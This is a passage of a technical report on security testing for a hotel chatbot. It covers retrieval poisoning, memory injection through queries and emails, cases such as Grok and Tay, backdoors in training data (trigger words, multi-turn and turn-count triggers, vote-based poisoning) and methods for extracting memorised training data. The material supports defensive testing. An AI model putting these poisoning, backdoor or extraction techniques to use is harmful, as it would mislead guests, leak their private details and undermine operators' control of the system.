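The ranking of the methods is also uncertain. Each figure comes from a single run, and the runs may not have used the same questions. ToxicRAG's success rate with Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions was 88% in the main comparison but 71% in a later test of different retrievers, although the stated settings were the same. This 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival in any column. Still, one planted text changed more than half of the answers with all four generators and all four retrievers.

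Lu and colleagues did not test a re-ranker. Re-rankers score how well a text fits the question, not whether it is true, so a relevant but false text could pass or even move up the ranking. The closest evidence is Zou and colleagues' test of CRAG, a RAG design that checks whether retrieved texts are relevant. With five planted texts per question, the attack still succeeded on 74–78% of questions, down from 91–99%.

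The evidence on larger models has a similar gap. The four generators in the ToxicRAG tests had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. PaLM 2 followed a single planted text about half the time. It had 540 billion parameters according to Zou and colleagues, but it dates from 2023. A current large model may be better at detecting that one source contradicts the others, or it may accept a plausible update. Operators who rely on one will have to test this themselves.

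### Planting a memory

A memory store is easier for an attacker to reach than a document collection because the chatbot writes to memory during normal use. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker only sends queries. The attacker tries to make the agent save a record that links a harmless kind of request to a harmful action, so that it misleads the agent when another user makes that kind of request.

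The attacker's first queries contain extra text that leads the agent to write the linking steps itself. The attacker then shortens this text with each query until the saved records look like those of an ordinary request. The paper reports a high success rate across several agents.

MINJA depends on users sharing a memory. If each user has a separate memory, as the paper recommends, attackers can mislead only themselves. The hotel assistant keeps a profile for each guest, so MINJA would not reach other guests unless the software mixed up the profiles. But reception staff also add notes to those profiles, and they may copy in text from a stranger's email.

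Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a similar route in July 2026. Their attacker can't talk to the agent and only sends its user an email or a calendar invitation. In one example, the attacker emails the user a false new address for a colleague, and the agent saves it as a fact. When the user later asks the agent to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

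The researchers gave five memory systems a simulated week of office work, then tried 16 such scenarios five times each, resetting the memory between attempts. They used four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The results at each stage were:

- **Saving.** The agents stored the planted content in about 98% of cases. The exceptions were two systems that rewrite incoming text before saving it, which sometimes removed the harmful part.
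- **Retrieval.** With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents retrieved the planted memory in about 94% of cases. With the other two models, some systems fell to around 60%.
- **Acting on it.** The agents did what the attacker wanted in about 60% of cases on average.

Torres and colleagues describe the last figure as a rate after retrieval. If it excludes cases where the agent never retrieved the memory, the share of all planted messages that led to a harmful action would be somewhat lower. In each test, the user also made the request the attacker had planned for. In real use, weeks might pass without a matching request, but a planted memory would also have many chances to match one.

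How a system stores its memories strongly affected whether it acted on a planted one. ExpeL, which saves records of past tasks as examples to learn from, was the least likely to do so, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think it treats a memory as an example rather than a fact. But when they sent the same systems an ordinary prompt injection, which is meant to take effect at once, ExpeL followed it in 92% of cases, while most of the others almost never did. An agent can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so a tester needs to run both. Existing detectors for prompt injection also missed many of the planted messages.

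These results come from simulated email and calendar tools and fairly small or inexpensive models. Torres and colleagues consider MINJA unrealistic because its attacker needs to talk to the agent, which for a personal assistant requires the user's login. That objection does not apply to a public chatbot with a shared memory, because anyone can talk to it.

### Planted text outside the laboratory

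In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant memories in people's AI assistants for advertising. The companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages. Clicking it opens the assistant with a prepared message, which contains both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different messages like this from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools make them easy to produce.

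Those figures count attempts and don't show how often an assistant saved the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it. They do establish the motive, since the attempts came from ordinary businesses looking for customers. In 2020, Ye and Li had already imagined a shop's bot that favours one company's products. The route also differs from those in the two memory experiments, because the user unknowingly submits the attacker's message.

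The other case did visible damage, though possibly nobody planned it. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later blamed an update to the code that feeds the chatbot. The company said that old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones (quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). It also said that the update was active for 16 hours and had nothing to do with the underlying language model (quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025).

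If that is right, anyone who could post on X could add to the text that shaped Grok's replies, without aiming a post at a particular question or working out how the search ranked it. However, the explanation comes from the company itself, and Musk had given a different one on 9 July. PolitiFact quotes him as saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which blames the messages people sent to it. Both explanations could be true, but they need different tests. A test of the company's explanation would change the posts that Grok reads and keep the user's message the same, and a test of Musk's would do the reverse.

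Neither case closely resembles the laboratory attacks. In most of the experiments, the attacker knows the question in advance, the planted text always gets into the store, and no editor removes it. The companies in Microsoft's report knew only the general subject of future questions and needed a click before anything could happen. The laboratory figures are best read as what an attacker can achieve once the text is in place. How likely it is to get there depends on each operator's staff, suppliers and software.

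### Planting harmless entries in the hotel's stores

The hotel's testers can measure the effect by planting entries in a private copy of the system. For bank details, they could use an invented account number that appears nowhere else. Any reply containing the full number then counts as a success, so nobody has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

1. **List who can add or change entries**, and how many they could alter before anyone would check. The translator can change up to five replies. A receptionist can add a note to any profile.
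2. **Choose the questions.** Someone other than the person writing the planted entries should collect 100 real or realistic questions about deposits. The writer may see a few examples but not the test questions, unless the aim is to test an attacker who knows the exact wording.
3. **Run every question before planting anything**, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks. Where a generator writes the reply, ask each question several times.
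4. **Plant one entry, then five**, and run the questions again after each change. Try a bare false statement and also one that explains why the old answer no longer applies.
5. **Record each stage separately.** Note whether the system accepted the entry, where it ranked, whether the generator received it, and whether the reply contained the marker.
6. **Run 200 questions on other subjects** to see whether the planted entries turn up where they shouldn't.

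Adding a reply and editing one need separate tests. An added reply has to outscore the correct one, as in the laptop example. But if a translator rewrites the correct reply, the false version replaces it and may keep its high rank in the search.

Suppose the tests give these invented results:

| Who plants the text | How many entries | Questions | Planted entry ranks first or reaches the generator | Reply contains the marker |
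|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 1 new reply | 100 about deposits | 22 | 22 |
| Translator | 5 new replies | 100 about deposits | 38 | 38 |
| Receptionist | 1 note in a guest's profile | 100 later requests from that guest | 81 | 46 |

The last two columns match for the translator because the selector sends the winning reply unchanged. They differ for the receptionist's note because the generator received it 81 times but followed it only 46 times. A developer can lower the second number by keeping the note from reaching the generator or by making the generator less likely to follow it. Without the separate counts, it would be hard to know which to try first.

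A result of 38 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate between about 29% and 48%, so small differences between two versions of the system may be due to chance. The testers should also convert the rate into numbers of guests. If the assistant handles 10,000 chats a month and 2% of them are about deposits, five planted replies would send the false account number to about 76 guests a month until somebody noticed. The receptionist's note succeeds more often but affects only one guest.

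Finally, the testers should delete the planted entries and run the questions again, because the marker may survive in a translated version, a backup index or a summary that the assistant wrote for its own memory. Searching the stored text for the marker may not be enough. Zhu, Jung and Szyller found in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (October 2026) that a text's influence can persist in saved computations after the text itself is gone.

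## Checking training conversations and user feedback for poisoning

Staff can delete a planted reply from a store, but the effects of poisoned training data are harder to undo because training spreads them across the model's parameters. The best-known warning is Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within 24 hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

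Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, later apologized (reported in Vanian (2016), *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted a "critical oversight" in Microsoft's preparations (quoted in Durusau (2016), *Not Understanding” was Tay’s Vulnerability?*).

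It is less clear how the messages changed Tay. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) also treats the case as poisoning through retraining, but notes that little technical information about it is available. Tay may also have drawn on recent messages without any change to its parameters, which is roughly how xAI explained Grok's posts nine years later. Deleting the messages would fix that problem, but it would not repair a model already retrained on them.

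### Where a hostile user enters the retraining loop

A chatbot that learns from its users goes through a cycle:

1. It talks with users, and the operator saves the conversations.
2. The developers choose which conversations to keep, using ratings or a filter for abuse and poor quality.
3. They cut these into training examples, each made up of the last few turns and the reply that should follow.
4. They fine-tune the model on the examples and release the new version, which starts the next cycle.

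A hostile user can enter at step 1 by typing messages and at step 2 by rating replies. The risk at step 3 depends largely on whose lines the model learns to imitate. Weeks and colleagues used only the users' lines, because a chatbot that trains on its own lines reinforces its own mistakes. But this means that an insult typed by a user becomes an example of a good reply.

If the hotel assistant learns only from its own well-rated replies, an attacker has to get it to produce the unwanted reply before rating it highly. This is harder, but an experiment with votes, described below, shows that it can work.

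### Automated users that teach abuse

Weeks and colleagues simulated one cycle without human users. Other chatbots played the ordinary users and held 24,000 ten-turn conversations with each of two targets. One was DD-BART, a 140-million-parameter model that the researchers had trained on everyday dialogues, and the other was a small version of BlenderBot. In a chosen share of the conversations, a program posing as a user inserted abuse.

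The researchers then retrained each target five times, each time on a random half of the examples. They tested every retrained version on 1,000 polite and 1,000 toxic messages. The table gives the share of toxic replies when the abuse came from a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments:

| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, polite messages | DD-BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, polite messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
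|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

After 1% of its training conversations were poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to about six of 5,000 polite messages and almost one in ten toxic messages. A tester who sent only polite messages could easily miss the attack. The true rates were probably higher, because the classifier that counted toxic replies missed about a third of toxic text when it was tested.

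BlenderBot resisted poisoning better than the other chatbot. Weeks and colleagues suspect that its earlier training on empathetic and engaging conversations helped, but they didn't test this separately, and the two chatbots also differ in size and training settings.

The same program could plant a backdoor by sending a polite message containing an ordinary but uncommon word, waiting for the chatbot's answer, and then sending abuse. With 1% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 0.1% of messages containing that word. The rate rose to 49% with 5% poisoned, 75% with 10% and 90% with 30%.

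On BlenderBot, the backdoor mostly failed until the researchers used abusive lines that were more similar to each other. With 30% of the training data poisoned, the trigger word then produced toxic replies more than 99% of the time, while other polite messages did so less than 1% of the time. That similarity also makes the poison easier to find. With 1% poisoned, the success rate averaged 7.4%, with a standard deviation of 11.1 points across the five runs. A tester who retrains only once could see a low success rate by chance and wrongly conclude that the data is safe.

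When 30% of the training data was poisoned, filtering out toxic examples before training cut DD-BART's rate of toxic replies to toxic messages from 60.5% to 5.9%. However, the filter had learned from abuse similar to the attacker's, an advantage few operators have. When the attacker reworded the abuse to avoid detection, the rate was 36.7% even with the filter. Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that Si and colleagues used, caught only 17.3% of the poison at its recommended threshold, so they lowered it.

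Later defences such as *Optimus* (2025) also try to limit toxicity when developers fine-tune on untrusted conversations. But a toxicity filter isn't designed to catch a polite reply that contains a fraudster's bank details.

### Telling helpful users from trolls

Meta studied what to do when some users give honest feedback and others lie. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a classifier on user-supplied labels to recognise unsafe messages. Half of the simulated users were honest "helpers" and half were "trolls", with about ten messages each.

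To find bad labels, the researchers split the data into parts, trained on all but one part, and compared the model's predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They could then remove single examples on which the two disagreed, or every example from a user with too many disagreements. These are the error rates of the final classifier for two kinds of troll:

| What the developers remove | Trolls who reverse most labels | Trolls who send only subtle unsafe messages and mark them safe |
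|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious examples | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 12% | 28% |
| All troll data, with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

With honest users only, the error rate was 4%. Using both methods came fairly close to perfect removal for the simpler trolls, because people who lie once tend to lie again. For the subtler trolls, every method in the table except perfect removal did worse than doing nothing.

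Removing suspicious users was especially misleading there, because it removed 63% of the troll data and no other data, yet the classifier's error rate rose from 21% to 38%. Developers should therefore judge a cleaning method by how well the resulting model performs, as well as by how much poison it catches.

Bad data is also common without an organised attack. Human reviewers rated 31% of users' messages to BlenderBot 3, a public Meta chatbot, as poor quality. They rated 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, as rude or inappropriate. In a sample of 527 messages, considering a user's other messages helped to identify the bad ones. Ju and colleagues did not study repeated retraining, so it is unclear whether mistakes would grow or shrink over several cycles.

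### Changing a model with votes alone

Some users can rate a chatbot's replies but cannot write training examples. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings alone can teach a model something false. Their simulated attacker asked the model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, and upvoted the reply when the model chose the false one. If the operator later trains on these votes, every user gets the new model.

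The main training method, called KTO, compares the model being trained with the earlier version:

r = log [P_new(reply | message) / P_old(reply | message)]

Training raises *r* for upvoted replies and lowers it for downvoted ones. The attacker needs a false reply that the model already gives some of the time, because a reply that never appears can't receive a vote and one that always appears has little room to become more likely.

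In most tests, the researchers mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones. When the model, Zephyr-7B, had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the share of false choices rose from 5% to 65%, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. That share was still 73% when only 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, so the attack worked even when honest votes far outnumbered poisoned ones.

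The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. On invented facts and news, the attack had no clear effect in the usual tests, and 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16% of the time. But 200 poisoned examples made the model write insecure code in 60% of programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily strengthen something a model can already do than teach it a new fact. They report that another training method, DPO, produced effects of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

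The votes were simulated and the models were small, and a commercial operator may have safeguards that the experiment lacked. By the same reasoning, though, a hostile visitor could probably make the hotel assistant curt more easily than teach it a particular account number.

### Triggers spread over a conversation

A backdoor can depend on more than one word. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, trained chatbots to misbehave only after two subjects came up in different turns. In one version, the user first asked about banks and later asked a harmful question about robbery. The training data contained 2,000 such conversations and more than 20,000 clean ones, including some in which only one trigger subject appeared and the chatbot answered safely.

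A poisoned version of Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model, gave harmful answers in 93% of conversations that contained both trigger subjects, compared with 3% for a version trained only on the clean data. When a harmful question contained no more than one trigger subject, the poisoned model gave a safe answer at least 96% of the time, so a test that tried one subject at a time would have missed the poisoning. Further training on 20,000 clean conversations reduced the rate of harmful answers only to 71%.

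The attacker in this experiment controls the entire training set, including the clean part. A dishonest model supplier is more likely to have that control than a hotel guest. The hotel's developers should therefore test the public base model too, since they can't learn what data its maker trained it on by checking records of their own 200,000 conversations.

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, point out that spreading a trigger over several turns makes the search for it much larger. With 10,000 candidate words, a tester running one test per second could try every one-word trigger in under three hours. Two words in separate turns give 100 million combinations, which would take more than three years. The paper also proposes a defence that adjusts word probabilities while the model writes, which cut the attack's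 success rate to 0.35% in the best case.

In some newer attacks, the user's messages contain no trigger. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates after a certain number of turns, regardless of what the user writes. The attacker plants it by tampering with the software that calculates the training loss, so checking only the training conversations would miss it. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the model writes the trigger into its own harmless answer and misbehaves later. Testers therefore need to run whole conversations, save both sides, and judge more than the final reply. According to *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), even studies of conversational backdoors usually measure success by a single target reply.

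### Why a small share can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. Researchers had long described poisoning by that share, which suggested that large datasets were safer.

Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, a trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

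Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. In a separate test, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

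Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found in November that adding clean data can strengthen an attack. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

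The likely reason is that the 5,000 lists always combine two features, the number task and the name. The model can't tell which one goes with German, and it tends to link German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. The ordinary lists contain the same task without German, so they leave the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model:

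L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here *L* is the strength of the backdoor from 0 to 1, *n_p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n_c* the number of clean ones. The value of *q* is 1 if the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants *a* and *c* represent the pull of the original model, and the researchers set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples:

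- No clean data: 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03
- 100,000 matching clean examples: 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

The formula reproduces the pattern but doesn't prove the explanation. It also can't account for the cases in which enough poison worked without clean data.

The effect was smaller for more harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. With that instruction present, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or hostile, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the examples were clean and had a normal instruction, the figure rose to 15.7%. The experiments used small models and mostly trained only a small set of added parameters, so the effect may differ in larger systems.

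Clarke's finding is compatible with Souly's. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, every dataset contained as many harmful requests without the trigger as with it. Because the datasets already provided this contrast, more ordinary data had less to add.

### What the numbers mean for the hotel

The hotel has 200,000 training conversations, so 1% is 2,000 conversations and 250 is 0.125%. At 20 chats a day, one visitor could produce 250 in 13 days but would need 100 days to produce 2,000, slightly longer than the three months between retrainings.

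However, hostile chats could make up a much larger share of a single update. Suppose the assistant handles 30,000 chats in three months and guests rate 3,000 of them highly. If the developers retrain only on highly rated chats, 250 hostile chats with high ratings would make up 7.7% of the new data (250 out of 3,250).

Still, 250 is not a universal threshold. The experiments found effects at quite different amounts:

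| Experiment | Type of training | Amount with a clear effect | Smaller amount with little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | Pretraining | 250 documents | 100 documents |
| Weeks and colleagues, trigger word in DD-BART | Retraining on chats | 5% of conversations, or 1,200 | 1%, or 240 |
| Clarke and colleagues, German answers | Fine-tuning with 100,000 clean examples | About 500 examples | Fewer than about 500 |
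| Hillel and colleagues, false news | Training on votes | 100 examples, on multiple-choice questions | Not established |

The counts for Weeks and colleagues refer to the full collection, and each run used half of its examples.

Pretraining and fine-tuning figures aren't interchangeable, partly because the examples differ in length. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, while 250 hotel replies of 40 tokens each would contain 10,000. Fine-tuning also changes a model that already has strong habits, such as politeness, while pretraining starts with none. Later training may weaken a backdoor planted in pretraining, whereas fine-tuned behaviour may go straight to customers. The amount of poison needed may also depend on whether the attacker wants gibberish, insults or false account numbers.

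The hotel should therefore measure its own threshold. The developers can add 50, 250, 1,000 or 2,000 harmless marked conversations to private copies of the training data, retrain several times with each amount, and count how often the marker appears in replies.

### Four checks and how they fail

**Provenance.** The developers should record each training conversation's account, date, language, source, rating and editors, so that if a problem appears, they can find everything else from the same source. These records may not show who wrote the text, since a trusted receptionist may have pasted in a stranger's words. The developers should keep the records in a separate database, because Clarke and colleagues warn that a label or template unique to one source can act as a trigger if it enters the training text. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such features but have not tested this as a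 defence.

**Limits per user.** Each user should be limited to a fixed number of conversations and votes, since a percentage allows more poison as the dataset grows. If the hotel accepts at most five chats per account in each cycle, an attacker needs 50 accounts to contribute 250. This makes the attack harder but still possible, especially as visitors can rate replies without logging in. Accepting training chats only from guests with a completed booking would be stricter, but the assistant would learn less from people still deciding whether to book. Spreading an attack over many accounts also weakens user-level troll detection, because each account has little history to judge.

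**Retraining without a suspect group.** Developers train one copy of the model on all the data and another on all the data except the suspect group, such as the chats from one week. They start both from the same earlier model, repeat the training with several random seeds, and compare the replies. Training a model only on the suspect chats is not a substitute. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, that test would have missed the 5,000 poisoned lists.

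Leaving a group out can also make a clean group look poisoned. If the developers had removed the 100,000 clean lists, the German answers would have disappeared even though those lists weren't poisoned. The developers can check for this by replacing the missing group with trusted conversations of the same kind. If the misbehaviour returns, the original group was probably supplying only a contrast with the poisoned data. The test can also miss poison spread across two groups. If 250 poisoned conversations are enough to cause the misbehaviour and each group contains 300, removing either group changes nothing, so the developers need to leave out some groups together.

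Testers can search for triggers by finding unusual phrases that often come before similar replies in the training data, adding them to ordinary messages, and comparing the old and new models' replies. This works best for short, fixed triggers. It fails when a trigger depends on several turns or on the number of turns, or when testers don't recognise the misbehaviour. A phrase that resembles the trigger may or may not activate the backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' tests, similar-looking triggers rarely did, while an instruction resembling Clarke and colleagues' trigger produced 9.5% harmful answers, compared with 15.7% for the real one.

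Even if none of 1,000 random test messages draws an abusive reply, the true rate for such messages could still be about 0.3%. And if none of the messages contains a backdoor's trigger, the test gives almost no evidence of whether the chatbot has that backdoor.

If the checks find poison, the developers should retrain from a version of the model that predates it. Training the poisoned model further on clean conversations may not be enough, since the backdoor in Hao and colleagues' Vicuna still worked in 71% of conversations after such training. The hotel therefore needs to keep its older models as well as its training records.

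## Measuring how much of its training conversations a model can repeat

The hotel's 200,000 training conversations contain guests' phone numbers, allergies and travel plans, and the generator may repeat some of these to a stranger even if nobody has poisoned the data. Researchers call it *memorisation* when a model's parameters retain particular training texts, and *extraction* when someone gets the model to output them.

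In 2017, alongside their tests with misspelt messages, Henderson and colleagues tested whether a seq2seq chatbot would repeat secrets from its training data. They added 10 secret message-and-reply pairs, about 0.1% of the total, to 10,000 pairs from the Ubuntu helpdesk conversations. Each secret pair had a five-word "key" as its message and a five-word secret as its reply. During training, they entered the keys and measured how accurately the model replied with the secrets.

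Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the words were random identifiers or ordinary English words, but was lower when they came from the Ubuntu conversations. This is probably because many other helpdesk messages contain words like "install" and lead to other replies, while nothing else in the training data resembles a string of random identifiers.

The set-up made extraction easy. The testers typed each key exactly, which a stranger could do only if they already knew half of the exchange. The 10,000 pairs were also few enough for a model to memorize many of them. Checking only the model's output also misses secrets it has partly learned.

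### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues developed a finer measure in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). It uses *canaries*, invented secrets that a tester puts into the training data to see whether the model memorises them.

In a first experiment, researchers added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a network on the text to predict one character at a time. Given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the network completed the number. It had about 600,000 parameters, far too few to memorize all the news.

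The probability of a canary is hard to interpret by itself, since a model may assign a sentence a low probability just because it is odd. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared each canary's probability with that of the same sentence containing other possible numbers. In one test, the canary was a sentence about a random nine-digit number. The model gave the inserted number the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

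They turn this rank into a score called *exposure*:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

A six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values. If the model ranks the true code first, the exposure is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9, which is the maximum. If the model ranks it 1,000th, the exposure is log₂ 1,000,000 − log₂ 1,000, or about 10.0.

| Rank of the true code | Exposure | Chance that a code the model never saw ranks this high |
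|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.3 | 1 in 10 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

Codes that the model never saw have an average exposure of about 1.4, so an exposure of 1 or 2 is not evidence that the model memorized a code. A tester who uses 100 canaries should also expect one to reach about 6.6 by chance.

Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation begins early in training, well before the model starts to get worse on new text, so stopping training early didn't prevent it. They also trained two models to nearly the same accuracy and found that one memorised a canary much more strongly than the other, so ordinary quality tests can't reveal the difference. Only differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, removed the problem, but it lowered the model's quality somewhat. Google used the exposure test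 on Smart Compose, a feature that suggests text to people writing emails.

### Why two canary tests can disagree

The result of a canary test depends heavily on how the tester sets it up. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI in October in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They fine-tuned chat models to turn rough emails into formal ones. Each canary email contained a sender's name, an address and a four-digit code, and the model had to include the code in its reply.

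In some canaries, the user's message already contained the code. The models learned to copy it from the message and couldn't recall it when the researchers removed it, even after seeing the example many times in training. In other canaries, the code appeared only in the reply, so the models had to learn the link between the sender and the code. They sometimes needed only a few repetitions to recall the code reliably.

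The training loss may explain this. A model that copies each digit with a probability of 0.99 has a loss of only 0.04 on the whole code, so training has little left to correct. If the model has to guess each digit instead, its loss starts at 9.2, and it can reduce that loss only by learning the code.

A generator trained on a hotel's conversations can learn to copy a phone number when the receptionist repeats it from the guest's message. If the receptionist instead looks up a door code and types it into the reply, the generator may memorise the code. All of Henderson and colleagues' secrets were like the door code, appearing in the reply but not in the message it answered.

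A canary's exposure also depended on when it appeared in training and how often the other canaries appeared. Canaries that appeared a few times late in training sometimes had higher exposure than others that appeared more often but earlier. In one test with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, Schwarzschild and colleagues mixed canaries that appeared between 2 and 64 times in the training data, and those that appeared twice had exposure well above chance. When every canary appeared just twice, exposure fell to chance.

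The frequent canaries may have taught the model to link names with codes, which would have made the rare ones easier to learn. The total number of canary examples also differed between the two tests, so the cause isn't certain. Either way, finding no leak with a few rare canaries doesn't show that a rare secret is safe in data full of similar secrets.

High exposure doesn't guarantee that a user will see the secret. The true code may rank first among all codes while the model is still more likely to write something other than a code, so testers also need to generate replies.

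### Telling whether a real text was in the training data

Canaries measure how well a model memorizes invented secrets. Researchers use membership inference to find out whether a particular real text was in the training data. The simplest version measures the text's perplexity, because models usually predict text they were trained on better than other text.

Generic phrases make low perplexity an unreliable sign that a text was in the training data. Suppose "How can I help you today?" has a perplexity of 3, even though the tester kept every conversation containing it out of the training data. A reply about a particular guest's cashew allergy was in the training data, and training lowered its perplexity from 90 to 40. Labeling everything under 10 as training text would get both wrong. Carlini and colleagues make the same point with "Mary had a little lamb", which should have a lower perplexity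 than four random words under any decent model of English.

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, avoided part of this problem by concentrating on rare words. Their test is for someone who suspects that a company has trained a model on their messages, and it works as follows:

1. The auditor trains several "shadow" models that do the same job as the suspect model, using public data. The auditor therefore knows whose text each shadow model has seen.
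2. For every word in a person's text, the auditor records how high the model ranks that word among all the words it could have written at that point.
3. A second program learns how these ranks differ between people whose text was in the training data and people whose text was not.
4. The auditor collects ranks from the suspect model and gives them to this program.

Common words rank high either way. A rare word ranks much higher when the model has already seen it in the same sentence.

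Song and Shmatikov tested a seq2seq dialogue model trained on film scripts, treating each character as a separate person, as well as a translation model and a next-word predictor. They trained the shadow models for the dialogue test on Ubuntu helpdesk conversations, so the auditor didn't need data on the same subject. They report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outsider, which is 0.5 for guessing.

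The AUC was 1 when the auditor could see the full word rankings and the models were trained on text from hundreds of people. A single query with rare words gave an AUC of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the task, and eight such queries gave an almost perfect AUC. For the dialogue model, the AUC stayed above 0.9 when the auditor could see only the 500 most likely words. The model predicted 28.3% of words correctly in its training data and 26.4% in new text, a difference so small that it gave little sign the model had retained any training data.

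However, a chatbot that returns only text doesn't show these rankings. The auditor must also already have the person's messages, so the test can show that a company used them but can't recover new ones. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) deals with the same question for machine translation.

### Recovering bookings from a task bot

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, tried to recover the training data itself. A task bot helps people book things such as restaurants and trains. After each user message, the model writes a *dialogue state*, a structured list of what the user wants so far, such as the type of food, the time and the number of people. Software uses the state to search a database, and the model then writes the reply.

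These states are a useful target for an attacker because they collect details from the whole conversation in one place. The model is also trained to generate them, whereas it only takes the user's words as input.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a 2023 language model, on 8,438 conversations from the MultiWOZ collection. They updated only a small set of added parameters, which makes it harder for a model to memorize its training data. In the first test, they gave the model only the marker that opens a dialogue state and generated 10,000 outputs with each sampling method. They removed duplicates, ranked the rest by how likely they were to come from the training data, and kept the top 100.

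The bot tended to produce an empty state, or to repeat the same few restaurants. Ordinary sampling produced 336 different states that matched the training data, with an average of only 1.6 details each. Ranking the outputs helped considerably:

| Sampling method | Correct states: all outputs | Top 100 by perplexity | Top 100 by debiased score | Correct values: all outputs | Top 100 by perplexity | Top 100 by debiased score |
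|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 14% | 26% | 42% | 15% | 61% | 70% |
| High temperature | 5% | 19% | 23% | 6% | 39% | 46% |
| Beam search with random choices | 12% | 23% | 40% | 11% | 67% | 76% |

A "value" is one detail, such as a restaurant's name. The paper's summary lists the best results without a partial state as 67% for values and 26% for full states, but those figures come from ranking by perplexity. The paper's own debiased score raised them to 76% and 42%.

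The debiased score corrects for generic phrases by comparing two probabilities:

score = log P(continuation | opening) / log P(continuation alone)

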